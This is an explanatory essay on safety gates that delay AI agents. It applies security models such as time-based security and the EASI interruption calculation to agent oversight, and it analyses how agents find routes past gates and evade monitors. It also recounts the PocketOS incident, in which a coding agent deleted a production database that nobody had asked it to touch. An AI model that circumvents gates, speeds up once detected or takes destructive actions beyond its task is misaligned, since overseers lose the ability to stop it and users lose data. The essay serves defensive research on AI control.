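# Safety gates that delay AI agents, and what the added time is worth

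## What does it mean for a safety gate to buy time?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, it can search an inbox, edit files, run code or send a payment, and it combines these steps to reach a goal someone has set. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's failures can do more harm than those of other AI systems because people have fewer chances to intervene.

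A safety gate is a check that an agent's proposed action must pass before the surrounding software carries it out. If the agent proposes to send $5,000 to some account, a separate program compares the proposal with a rule and allows or blocks the payment. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects the action and the state it would change, then admits or refuses it. The verifier will also refuse some valid actions, which is tolerable because the agent can usually try again. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives a reason for putting the check outside the model. When an agent deletes a record, the harm comes from using more authority than the user granted, and the model's input doesn't contain the information needed to detect this.

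Many gates can be bypassed because they block one way of causing a harm but leave other, usually slower, ways open. Such a gate can still be useful, since a slower way gives people more time to notice what is happening and stop the agent. How useful it is depends on how long the agent takes to cause the harm another way and how long people take to notice and stop it.

### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

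The most ambitious proposal for gating an AI system comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to carry quantitative safety guarantees of the kind that other safety-critical industries already work with, and they build the guarantee from three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain that description is;
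- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks the system or its output against the other two and produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of a violation.

In this scheme, the verifier must approve every output of the AI system before it reaches the world, but the system can remain a black box.

Under their definition, the world model must also cover all future effects that bear on the specification. For an agent that handles a company's payments, the specification could require that the company never lose more than a certain sum to an unapproved recipient. The verifier would then have to consider both the next payment and what that payment makes possible. Because a full guarantee of this kind covers the outcome, the agent could not violate the specification through a series of small steps, provided the world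 model is right.

That proviso weakens a guarantee about a long stretch of behaviour much more than one about a single action. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound: if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy proven safe relative to the model should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 99.9% for a single step, about 95% for 50 steps and about 37% for 1,000.

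In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a related guardrail that does not require a formal proof for each action. A separate AI system, trained to explain the world rather than pursue goals in it, would estimate the probability that a candidate action causes harm. The action would go ahead only if that probability were within the level of risk people are willing to tolerate.

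### Why verify only a few actions?

Nobody can currently apply the full framework to a frontier agent. Casper and colleagues say that existing methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. One difficulty is writing the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write specifications for systems such as aircraft controllers, but a requirement such as "never give harmful advice" needs a detailed model of the world and a definition of harm that people would accept. Narrow properties are far easier, and the near-term targets they suggest include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a machine that provably rejects logins without the right credentials.

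A developer might therefore write exact rules for a handful of dangerous actions and leave everything else the agent does unverified. Testing the agent beforehand only partly makes up for this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Casper and colleagues call it impossible for a person to approve every step in a long chain of actions. They also cite warnings from Anthropic and Perplexity about approval fatigue, in which users who see many prompts start to approve without looking.

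Several designs already gate selectively. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), an agent running an unverified package of instructions must get human approval for each irreversible call, while reversible calls pass through a buffer. *ActGov* (2026) uses formally verified policies to allow or deny each tool call that an unverified language model proposes. There is no agreement on which actions to gate. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) also checks reversible changes, on the grounds that the means to undo them may not exist. For example, a click can trigger an event elsewhere that no later click can undo.

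A developer who gates only some actions verifies those actions but not the outcome. A *route* is any sequence of steps by which an agent could cause a given harm. Gating one action closes the routes that require it but leaves the others open.

This happens in ordinary office work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, but the file contains the raw invoice rows. Nothing in the agent's request reveals this, so a check on that single action passes it.

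Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, show that for some policies, better checks on single actions would not help. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal whether a slot in someone's calendar is free but not why another slot is busy. If the slots it offers vary with the hidden reason, they leak information, but each offer looks proper by itself and only a comparison of two runs exposes the leak. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm catches no violation of this type. They also found that a live agent broke a consent policy in 22 of 60 runs by combining steps that were each permitted. A guard that looked only at the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that took the combination into account eliminated the failure. Some routes past a gate can therefore be closed once somebody has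 thought of them, while others also require a different kind of monitoring or a tolerance for false alarms.

### Walls and speed bumps

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers and installs a gate that refuses any payment above $1,000 unless a manager approves it. The company worries about losing $50,000 to a wrong account. Without the gate, the agent could send that much in seconds with one transfer. The gate still permits 50 payments of $1,000, but if the payment system accepts one payment every ten minutes, the fiftieth goes out eight hours and ten minutes after the first.

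A safety gate buys time when it delays a harm without making it impossible. The same gate can prevent one harm and only delay another. For example, a gate that blocks any single unapproved payment of $50,000 may only slow down an agent that can lose the same amount through smaller payments. Whether a gate can be bypassed therefore depends on which harm is meant, and a claim to have "verified" an agent's dangerous actions can be true even if the agent can still cause the harm.

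The company could also lengthen the delay. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, checks each payment against rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. A daily limit of $5,000 would stretch the same loss over at least nine days, and a monthly limit of $10,000 would stretch it over about four months. If the company reads its bank statements, a long enough delay works about as well in practice as a complete block.

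Real gates also leak, meaning that they sometimes let through what they should block. This is a separate defect from leaving another route open. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor as a gate, it cut the rate of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. Human approvers let more through. In the same paper's study of 80 volunteers, people who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, and people who saw the paper's purpose-built interface still approved 29 of 120. A gate adds no time when it leaks, so an average delay over many attempts can hide a fair number of attempts with no delay.

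### The timeline

The company's bad day might go as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent sends the first $1,000 to the wrong account |
| 12:00 | A monitor raises an alarm |
| 12:30 | An employee has worked out what the alarm is about |
| 13:30 | A manager decides to act and orders a stop |
| 13:35 | The agent can no longer send payments |
| 17:10 | The fiftieth payment would have gone out |

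The *delay* is the extra time that the gate adds to the fastest route still open to the agent. Here it is about eight hours and ten minutes, since the direct transfer takes seconds. *Detection latency* is the time from the first harmful step to the first alarm about it, here three hours. *Response time* is the time from the alarm until the agent can do no more harm. It includes assessing, deciding and stopping, and is 95 minutes here. The last five minutes of that are the *stop time*, which runs from the order to stop until the agent can no longer act. *Time remaining* is the time from the alarm until the harm is complete if nobody intervenes, here five hours and ten minutes.

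The response fits easily into the time remaining. By 13:35 the agent has sent 28 payments, so the company loses $28,000 and keeps $22,000. This harm grows with each payment. If it had come only with the last step, as when someone needs every piece of a document to use it, the same stop would have prevented all of it. Without the gate, and with everything else unchanged, the money would be gone three hours before the alarm.

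If the alarm comes at 16:00 instead, with the same gate in place, the time remaining shrinks to 70 minutes. The response still takes 95 minutes, so the agent stops at 17:35, after the last payment. The company loses all $50,000, even though the gate added as much delay as before.

Delay depends on the fastest route still open to the agent, so a developer cannot determine it from the gate alone. If the agent also holds a company credit card with no such limit, the delay falls to the time a card payment takes, however strict the rule on transfers is. Delay is also different from the time the gate spends checking. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into rules for tool calls, reports an average decision time of 3 microseconds, with simulated runs taking 21.3 seconds under the gate and 20.1 seconds without it. Even a gate that decides this quickly can delay an agent by hours, and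 a slower gate may add very little delay.

The gate may also change the detection latency. Splitting a $50,000 transfer into fifty $1,000 payments gives a monitor fifty chances to notice something instead of one. But each payment is less likely to be noticed, because $1,000 is a routine amount and $50,000 is conspicuous. Whether detection becomes faster or slower overall depends on whether the monitor tracks the total across payments.

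### The claim to be examined

The delay from a gate that an agent can bypass is only as useful as what monitoring, incident response and shutdown can accomplish in that time.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a plan to shut down a coding agent once someone has confirmed that it is scheming. It raises the objection that detection and shutdown take time, so the agent's code could reach a product and do harm first. Its answer is to put a gate where new code joins the shared codebase, so that no code goes further without review. The code then waits until someone reviews it, and people don't have to detect and shut down the agent before its code ships. For code that has already got through, the plan is to trace everything the agent contributed and remove it, which again requires people to act before the code does harm.

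*Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position on ordinary software work, where bad design decisions are more of a worry than sabotage. It proposes deliberately slowing or pausing agents, and weighs the opportunities for oversight a pause creates against the time and human attention it takes and the output lost. A pause is a poor one if it comes before a person has enough information to judge. The paper is a research agenda based on a review of 20 sources, and it does not measure how much a pause helps.

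A gate that lengthens an agent's route adds steps at which the agent can make a mistake or run out of budget, so it may prevent some harm even if nobody is watching. This benefit comes from a lower chance that the agent succeeds, not from the added time, so anyone estimating the gate's value should count it separately. The response to a warning also need not involve a person. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, then notes that automated limits can act on a warning before anyone understands the problem.

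Other considerations lower the value of the added time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates an old finding about automation, that people find it harder to intervene reliably as systems become more capable. An hour of warning may therefore be worth less with a capable agent than with a less capable one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that emergency switches and rollbacks may not always work on agents, particularly once an agent has done something irreversible.

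Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest supplementing verification by monitoring the AI system while it runs and disabling it if the world model starts to look wrong. Disabling a system can be dangerous, as with the controller of a moving car, so they add that a trustworthy backup system should be ready to take over and reach a safe state. They also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

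All of these measures depend on a response, including the limited period. If the payment agent's permission expired after four hours, the agent would stop after 24 of the 50 payments, even without an alarm. But at 13:00 a person or program has to decide whether to renew the permission. If that check misses the 24 payments, the agent goes on to send the other 26.

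## When is a delay long enough to stop an attack?

A delay is long enough if people can notice the attack and stop it before the harm is complete. Security engineers worked out how to check this decades before AI agents existed. Computer security uses a one-line rule, while nuclear security uses a longer calculation that accounts for an alarm coming late or not at all.

### Protection, detection and reaction

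Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed measuring the security of a computer network in units of time. A network is secure if

$$P > D + R$$

where $P$ is the protection time (how long the safeguards hold an intruder up), $D$ is the time it takes to detect the intruder and $R$ is the time it takes to react.

For the company whose agent pays a wrong account in fifty instalments, $P$ is 8 hours and 10 minutes. If the alarm comes after 3 hours, $D + R$ is 4 hours and 35 minutes, which is soon enough. If it comes after 7 hours, $D + R$ is 8 hours and 35 minutes, which is too late.

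Schwartau doubts that anyone can measure $P$ for a real network, because software fails unpredictably, administrators misconfigure their safeguards, and new vulnerabilities appear daily. He therefore sets $P$ to zero and treats $D + R$ as the *exposure time*, during which an intruder can act freely. His example is a jewellery shop with an ordinary glass window. If sensors detect the break-in within a second and the robbers expect the police after two minutes, the exposure time is 121 seconds. The owner should ask how much the robbers can steal in that time. For a network, he supposes that detection takes 10 seconds, notifying someone takes 2 minutes, getting that person to a place where they can act takes 5 minutes, and fixing the problem takes 2 minutes. The exposure time is then 9 minutes and 10 seconds, almost all of it reaction time. He thinks companies overlook reaction time, and says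 that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours.

Exposure time is useful when harm builds up steadily. For the payment company, every ten minutes of exposure cost another $1,000. Setting $P$ to zero is also right for any attempt on which a gate leaks. But doing so can't help anyone decide whether to build a gate, because it assumes that the gate adds no time.

The inequality also needs a single detection time, $D$, but a monitor might catch an agent at its first step, at its fourth, or not at all.

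### The EASI calculation

Nuclear security engineers got around this by giving every step of an attack its own chance of detection. Sandia Laboratories' *A Systematic Approach to the Conceptual Design of Physical Protection Systems* (1978), written for the US Department of Energy, lists detection, delay and response among the basic functions of a safeguards system. Bennett (1977) had already combined the three in *EASI* (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), a method that runs on a pocket calculator. It estimates the *probability of interruption*, the chance that an alarm goes off and the response arrives before the harm is complete.

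*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) sets out the mathematics. The analyst chooses one route and divides it into steps. For each step, the analyst enters an average duration, a standard deviation and the probability that a sensor at the start of the step detects the intruder. The analyst also enters an average and a standard deviation for the response time.

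1. **Find the chance of an alarm at each step.** This is the chance of detection times the chance that the message gets through to the people who respond: $P(A_i) = P(D_i)\,P(C)$.

2. **Find the chance that the response arrives in time.** The time remaining at step $i$, written $T_i$, is the total duration of that step and all later ones. The response is in time if $T_i$ exceeds the response time $T_R$. If both are independent and normally distributed, this has probability

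$$P(R \mid A_i) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{E(T_i) - E(T_R)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T_i) + \mathrm{Var}(T_R)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A response that takes exactly as long as the average time remaining therefore has a 50% chance of arriving in time.

3. **Add up the steps.** The probability of interruption is

$$P(I) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(R \mid A_i)\,P(A_i)\prod_{j<i}\bigl(1 - P(A_j)\bigr)$$

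The product at the end is the chance that no earlier step set off an alarm. Each term therefore covers the case where the first alarm comes at step $i$ and still leaves enough time.

4. **Allow for a response that arrives but fails.** The effectiveness of the whole system is $P(E) = P(I)\,P(N)$, where $P(N)$ is the *probability of neutralisation*, the chance that a response which arrives in time actually stops the intruder.

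The last formula comes from the International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a text for people who protect nuclear sites. At a nuclear site, neutralising an attacker means capturing them, killing them or making them flee. For an AI agent, $P(N)$ is the chance that revoking its access or shutting it down ends its ability to cause the harm.

In the same text, an intrusion counts as detected only if a sensor picks up the intruder, the signal reaches someone, and that person judges it to be genuine. The detection probability is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. If a monitor flags 90% of an agent's harmful steps but the reviewer dismisses half of those flags as false alarms, the detection probability is 0.45.

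### A worked example

Suppose that an agent could cause some harm in 2 minutes without a gate. A gate closes that route, and the fastest remaining route has four steps, which take 20, 60, 30 and 10 minutes. The gate therefore adds 118 minutes. A monitor has one chance to raise an alarm at the start of each step, and an alarm becomes more likely as the agent's purpose becomes more obvious. For simplicity, assume that every alarm reaches the people who respond and that all times are known exactly, so we can tell for certain whether each response will arrive in time.

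| Step | Duration (minutes) | Chance of an alarm | Time remaining at the start (minutes) | Chance that the first alarm comes here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 120 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.270 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.315 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.284 |

The first alarm comes at step 3 if the monitor misses the agent twice and then catches it, which has probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315. About 3% of attempts raise no alarm.

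The probability of interruption is the sum of the last column over the steps that begin with more time remaining than the response takes. The table below gives this probability for three response times, and the overall effectiveness if attempts to stop the agent work 80% of the time.

| Response time | Last alarm that is early enough | Probability of interruption | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
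| 45 minutes | Step 2 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 30 minutes | Step 3 | 0.685 | 0.55 |
| 5 minutes | Step 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

Without the gate, all three probabilities of interruption would be zero, because even the 5-minute response is slower than the 2-minute direct route. So the same 118-minute delay raises the probability of interruption by 0.37 for one company and 0.97 for another.

In 63% of attempts, no response arrives in time, even though the route takes 120 minutes and the response takes only 45. The monitor usually misses the early steps, and by the time it is likely to notice anything, only 40 or 10 minutes are left. Comparing the total delay with the response time would therefore have been misleading here.

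### Which minutes count

The *critical detection point* is the last point on a route at which an alarm still leaves enough time to respond. For the company with the 45-minute response, it is the start of step 2. The most reliable alarm on the route, at step 4, comes too late for this company to stop the attack. The monitor catches the agent 97% of the time over the whole route, but that figure includes alarms that come too late.

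Suppose the company can lengthen one step by ten minutes. If it lengthens the last step, an alarm at step 3 leaves 50 minutes instead of 40, which is enough for the 45-minute response. The probability of interruption then rises from 0.37 to 0.685. If it lengthens the first step, the probability stays at 0.37. The agent reaches steps 2, 3 and 4 ten minutes later, but an alarm at any of them leaves as much time as before. An alarm at the start of step 1 leaves 130 minutes instead of 120, but 120 was already enough.

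In general, extra time improves the odds of stopping an attack only if it comes after an alarm that would otherwise have been too late. The response can't begin until there is an alarm, so any time the agent spends before then doesn't help the responders. The International Training Course calls delay without prior detection "not meaningful", except possibly as a deterrent.

The exception is when a longer step gives the monitor more chances to notice something. If the ten extra minutes on step 1 let the monitor take a second look, with the same 0.1 chance of an alarm, the probability of interruption rises from 0.37 to 0.433. Without that second look, the extra minutes would leave the probability at 0.37.

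The value of extra time also rises in jumps. In the example, adding up to 5 minutes to the last step doesn't change the probability. Adding more than 5 raises it to 0.685, where it stays until the added time exceeds 35 minutes and the alarm at step 4 becomes useful too. Speeding up the response by the same number of minutes has the same effect, so the company can choose whichever is cheaper.

Bennett and Sasser work through a case in which a good sensor sits just past the critical detection point. A saboteur climbs a fence, crosses open ground and goes through two locked doors to reach a vital component. A camera outside has a 0.3 chance of detecting him, and a sensor on the first door has a 0.97 chance. When the door sensor goes off, he is on average 3.6 minutes from his target, but the guards need 4 minutes to respond. Messages get through to them 90% of the time. The probability of interruption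 is 0.35, of which the door sensor contributes only 0.08. A better camera, with a 0.8 chance of detection, would raise the total to 0.75. Cutting the guards' response time to 2 minutes instead would raise it to 0.91. By the same formula, an extra minute of delay at the second door would raise it to about 0.87, while an extra minute at the fence would leave it at 0.35.

Protection can even be better when the delay is shorter. In one of the International Training Course's examples, an intruder who forces a door takes 84 seconds to get through it and has a 0.6 chance of setting off an alarm. An intruder with a stolen credential takes only 20 seconds, but the chance of an alarm is 0.9. Both still need 224 seconds after the door, and the guards take 120 seconds to respond, so the difference in protection depends only on how likely the alarm is. The probability of interruption is 0.64 for the slow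 intruder and 0.91 for the fast one.

Whether a delay is long enough also depends on when the harm is complete. Bennett and Sasser's other example is a theft from a comparable site, with the same 4-minute response. The thief has to get back out with the material, which gives the guards more time and more chances to detect him, and the probability of interruption is 0.91. An AI agent that deletes a database is like the saboteur, because the harm is done once it reaches its target, but an agent trying to copy the database to an outside server has more steps to complete after reaching it.

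### How far to trust the result

All these numbers depend on assumptions that fit a fence and two doors better than they fit software.

EASI assumes that each alarm has an independent chance of detecting the intruder. This is reasonable for a camera and a door sensor, which tend to fail for different reasons. But if a single monitor watches everything an AI agent does, an agent that looks harmless to it at step 1 probably also looks harmless at step 2. In the extreme case, any attempt that sets off one alarm also sets off all the later, more sensitive ones, so the earlier alarms detect no attempts that the later ones would miss. The probabilities of interruption in the worked example then fall from 0.37, 0.685 and 0.97 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9.

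A shared communications fault causes the same problem. In Bennett and Sasser's theft example, the probability of interruption with a 2-minute response is 0.98, even though only 90% of messages get through. That is possible if messages fail independently, because a later alarm can still reach the guards. But if the radio is dead throughout one attack in ten, the true probability can't be above 0.9.

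*Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (Yadav, Christian and colleagues, 2022) counts the assumption of statistical independence among the simplifications that make this kind of calculation conservative. But when alarms share a blind spot, that assumption seems to make the system look safer than it is.

The example also assumed that all the times are known exactly. If the response instead takes 45 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, an alarm at step 3 is sometimes early enough, and the probability of interruption rises from 0.37 to about 0.47. For a 30-minute average, the same uncertainty lowers the probability from 0.685 to about 0.64, because some responses now come too late. Added delay also now raises the probability gradually instead of in jumps. With the 45-minute average, ten more minutes on the last step would raise it from 0.47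 to 0.59, a much smaller gain than before, and ten more on the first step would still have essentially no effect.

Practitioners handle uncertain times differently. The International Training Course uses a simplified version of EASI with a single planned response time. Guards should be able to meet this time in a high percentage of cases, so it should normally be longer than their average. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2014) instead treated the detection and communication probabilities as uncertain too, and ran 5,000 trials to get a spread of possible values for the probability of interruption. When the inputs are guesses, a spread represents the uncertainty better than a single figure. But it can't make up for missing data, and Bennett warned at the outset that the method is only useful if the analyst can identify the important attack sequences and find data that fit them.

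*Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, by MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, extends the method to attacks that combine physical and computer intrusion. In their simulation, an intruder moves through rooms and network zones. Each connection has safeguards with a delay and a chance of detection, and a clock starts when the intruder is first detected. The prototype worked, but they had to use notional values for the safeguards. They say that researchers have measured detection and delay for physical safeguards, but that data for computer safeguards are not widely available. Estimates of how long a gate delays an AI agent are uncertain for similar reasons.

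MacDonald and colleagues also drop the assumption that the intruder carries on as before after an alarm. Their intruder is stealthy until the system detects him, then switches to whatever is fastest. This undermines the calculation because the time remaining depends on his speed after the alarm. Suppose the agent in the worked example could halve the length of its remaining steps once it noticed an alarm. The 45-minute response would still have a 0.37 chance, since the alarms at steps 1 and 2 leave 60 and 50 minutes. But the 30-minute response would drop from 0.685 to 0.37, and the 5-minute response from 0.97 to 0.685. A developer who times an agent while it is being careful may therefore overestimate how long people will have to respond once it speeds up.

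An intruder can also pick a different route. EASI analyses one route at a time, but a typical facility has hundreds, according to the International Training Course. The course therefore rates a site by its worst route, assuming that an adversary looking for weak security can find it. If the agent in the example had another way to cause the same harm, with a 0.2 probability of interruption, the company should plan on 0.2 and deal with that route before spending anything on lengthening the four-step one.

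Multiplying $P(I)$ by $P(N)$ is correct as long as $P(N)$ is the chance of stopping this intruder on this route after this particular interruption. In practice, an analyst may take the two numbers from separate models that don't describe the same attack. A slide in the International Training Course calls this way of estimating a route's effectiveness "now-discredited", and the course keeps it only because teaching time is limited. Analysts of real sites write a detailed scenario and simulate the whole confrontation. For an AI agent, it would similarly be a mistake to assume that a stop procedure that works 80% of the time in routine tests will work just as often 5 minutes before the end of an attack.

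Yadav and colleagues point out that the calculation is cautious in at least one way, because it counts an attack as successful once the intruder finishes his last task, though the harm may come later. If saboteurs destroy a reactor's power supply, operators have some time to connect portable equipment before the core is damaged. In simulations of four attacks on a hypothetical plant, counting these efforts lowered the combined probability of core damage from 0.63 to 0.26. Likewise, if a bank can recall a transfer for an hour after it goes out, that hour counts as part of the time remaining.

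EASI is probably better for finding weak points and comparing possible improvements than for predicting how often an attack will fail. Sandia Laboratories first used a cruder calculation with a fixed response time, like the one in the worked example, to pick out the worrying routes from a large number. It then examined these more closely with EASI, and kept slow simulations of the full confrontation for the few that remained.

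### The same race as a requirement for AI oversight

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) arrives at much the same condition for AI agents by a different method. It applies hazard analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI company whose coding agents work on the company's own software. Its definition of losing control includes a time limit: people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

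One of the eight hazards they identify is that the agent works faster than the oversight system can detect a problem and intervene. They derive three requirements from it:

- For any safety-relevant action, detection and intervention must be faster than the agent. (The paper's wording compares a latency with a velocity, but the natural reading is that $D + R$ must be shorter than the time the agent needs.)
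- If the agent is too fast, the system must notice this and either slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up.
- If the agent has already caused losses in this way, the company must halt it, audit what it did, repair the harm and redesign the system before the agent resumes work.

The first requirement is in effect Schwartau's inequality, and the second covers what to do when it fails. Slowing the whole agent down, unlike lengthening one chosen step, doesn't require anyone to know in advance where the alarm will come. If the agent in the worked example ran at half speed, an alarm at step 3 would leave 80 minutes, and the figure for the company with the 45-minute response would rise from 0.37 to 0.685. However, all of the agent's legitimate work would also take twice as long.

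Taken literally, the first requirement is stricter than anything EASI could certify, because it covers every safety-relevant action and makes no allowance for an alarm that fails to go off. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and derived their requirements by inverting the hazards. They give no probabilities, and they decline to rank the hazards because the operating data needed to do so are not public. Their analysis therefore supports the claim that an AI company needs to win this race but doesn't show how often companies currently lose it.

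The public documents give some reason for concern. In the arrangement that Carlucci and colleagues reconstruct from them, human review comes about 30 minutes after an agent's interaction ends, and they ask whether this is quick enough given how fast agents act. They also say that OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their monitoring of internal agents as offline, with reviews after a session is complete, so a warning about some code may arrive after the company has merged it. Some sessions last for hours or a whole day. If the alarm can only come after the session, adding ten minutes or even ten hours of delay within it doesn't help people interrupt a harm that is complete before the session ends. Delay would matter if the harm needed a later step, such as releasing the code to customers, or if something checked the agent while it was still working. The arrangement does include such checks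 in the most autonomous kinds of use, where automated classifiers can block individual actions.

Carlucci and colleagues also describe how an order to shut down an agent can come too late. Staff may see the need for it but have to wait for the company's decision procedure, or the warning may be sitting in a queue. Both delays lengthen $D + R$. Automated systems may also pick up the agent's harmful output and pass it on before the order arrives, which shortens $P$. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers regularly give auditors figures on monitoring coverage and on the time from alert to intervention. An auditor could use those figures to estimate two of the inputs to an EASI calculation, but would still need to know how long the agent takes to get round the gate.

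## How much delay does a gate impose on an AI agent?

Because a gate's delay depends on every route to the harm, it equals the agent's fastest time with the gate minus its fastest time without it:

$$\text{delay} = \min_r t_r^{\text{with gate}} - \min_r t_r^{\text{without gate}}$$

where $t_r$ is the time the agent needs to complete the harm by route $r$. If the gate closes a route altogether, that route's time becomes infinite.

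Suppose an agent could cause some harm by three routes, which take 2 minutes, 5 minutes and 3 hours. A gate that closes only the 2-minute route adds 3 minutes, because the agent can still take the 5-minute one. A gate that closes only the 5-minute route adds no delay. Together, the two gates add 2 hours and 58 minutes. A developer who rates each gate separately could therefore dismiss both.

Engineers who protect nuclear sites try to ensure that no route is much quicker than the others. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, lists this as a design principle called "balanced delay".

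### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The nine seconds cover only the final request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Crane doesn't say how long the agent spent on the earlier steps.

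Railway already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume when a customer requested it from the dashboard, the web page for managing their services, and the customer could undo the request in the meantime. But Railway immediately carried out deletions requested through its API, the channel that other software uses. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf that the agent used the API. The 48-hour hold therefore added no delay. Abdelwahab also says that agents tend to work through the API, while people mostly use the dashboard and other tools that already had protections. An agent was therefore most likely to take the ungated route, even if it wasn't trying to avoid the delay.

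Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explains that the 48-hour window in the company's documentation applied only to deletions from the dashboard. A customer who read about the window could easily have believed it covered every deletion.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the hold to the API, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Crane says he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so under the new rule he would have had almost two days left to undo the deletion. The hold still covers only volume deletion, so an agent that can destroy the records another way doesn't have to wait.

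Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the damage. Crane wrote that the backups were gone, that he had restored a three-month-old copy, and that after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Abdelwahab later wrote that the backups had only looked unavailable and that Railway had recovered all the data. A full recovery would mean that no records were permanently lost, but it came too late for the rental companies that had no record of the customers arriving on Saturday morning.

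### Why a person's time is a poor guide

A developer might estimate the delay by asking a skilled engineer to find a way round the gate. If the engineer needs 40 hours, the gate may not delay an AI agent by the same amount.

An agent would probably need less time than a person. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete successfully. The agents take fewer actions, look up fewer things and often write code in one go.

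An agent also works at night. An engineer who starts at 09:00 on Monday and works eight hours a day, without breaks, finishes 40 hours of work at 17:00 on Friday. An agent that works at the same pace finishes at 01:00 on Wednesday, and an agent four times as fast finishes at 19:00 on Monday.

This applies only when the delay comes from work the agent has to do. Railway's hold lasts 48 hours however fast the agent is. At one payment every ten minutes, the fifty payments in the earlier example take 8 hours and 10 minutes whoever sends them. An enforced wait therefore gives a company a more predictable delay than a difficult task does.

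The wait has to apply to all agents together, though. If each agent has its own ten-minute wait, ten agents can send the fifty payments in five rounds, and the last payments go out 40 minutes after the first.

### Many agents at once

Suppose that one agent needs 40 hours on average to find a way round a gate, and that this time is exponentially distributed. That means its chance of succeeding in the next minute is always the same, however long it has already tried. The chance that it is still searching after $t$ hours is $e^{-t/40}$. If $n$ agents search independently, the chance that all of them are still searching is

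$$\left(e^{-t/40}\right)^n = e^{-nt/40}$$

The time until the first of $n$ agents succeeds is also exponentially distributed, with an average of $40/n$ hours. For 100 agents, the average is 24 minutes. There is a 10% chance that at least one of them succeeds in the first two and a half minutes and a 92% chance that at least one succeeds within an hour, compared with 2.5% for a single agent. A hundred agents is a plausible number, since hundreds took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

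The 100 agents still do 40 hours of work between them on average, so a company could cap their combined running time. With a cap of 10 agent-hours, the chance that an agent finds a way round the gate is 22%, whether one agent uses all ten hours or a hundred agents use six minutes each.

The 24-minute figure holds only if the search is easy to divide among agents. METR similarly says of its own tasks that a thousand separate one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task, because many workers could do them in parallel. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, since each fix reveals the next problem. If getting around the gate takes 20 hours of steps that must happen in order, plus a search that takes 20 hours on average, 100 agents cut the average total only from 40 hours to 20 hours and 12 minutes.

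**Shared failures** also weaken the result, because copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to the limit of the agent's ability. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose gates behave like those tasks, and an agent has a 50% chance on the mixed third. A single attempt would then get past a randomly chosen gate half the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 99.9% of the time. Because failures are shared, the figure is 67%, and more attempts would not help with the gates this model can't get past.

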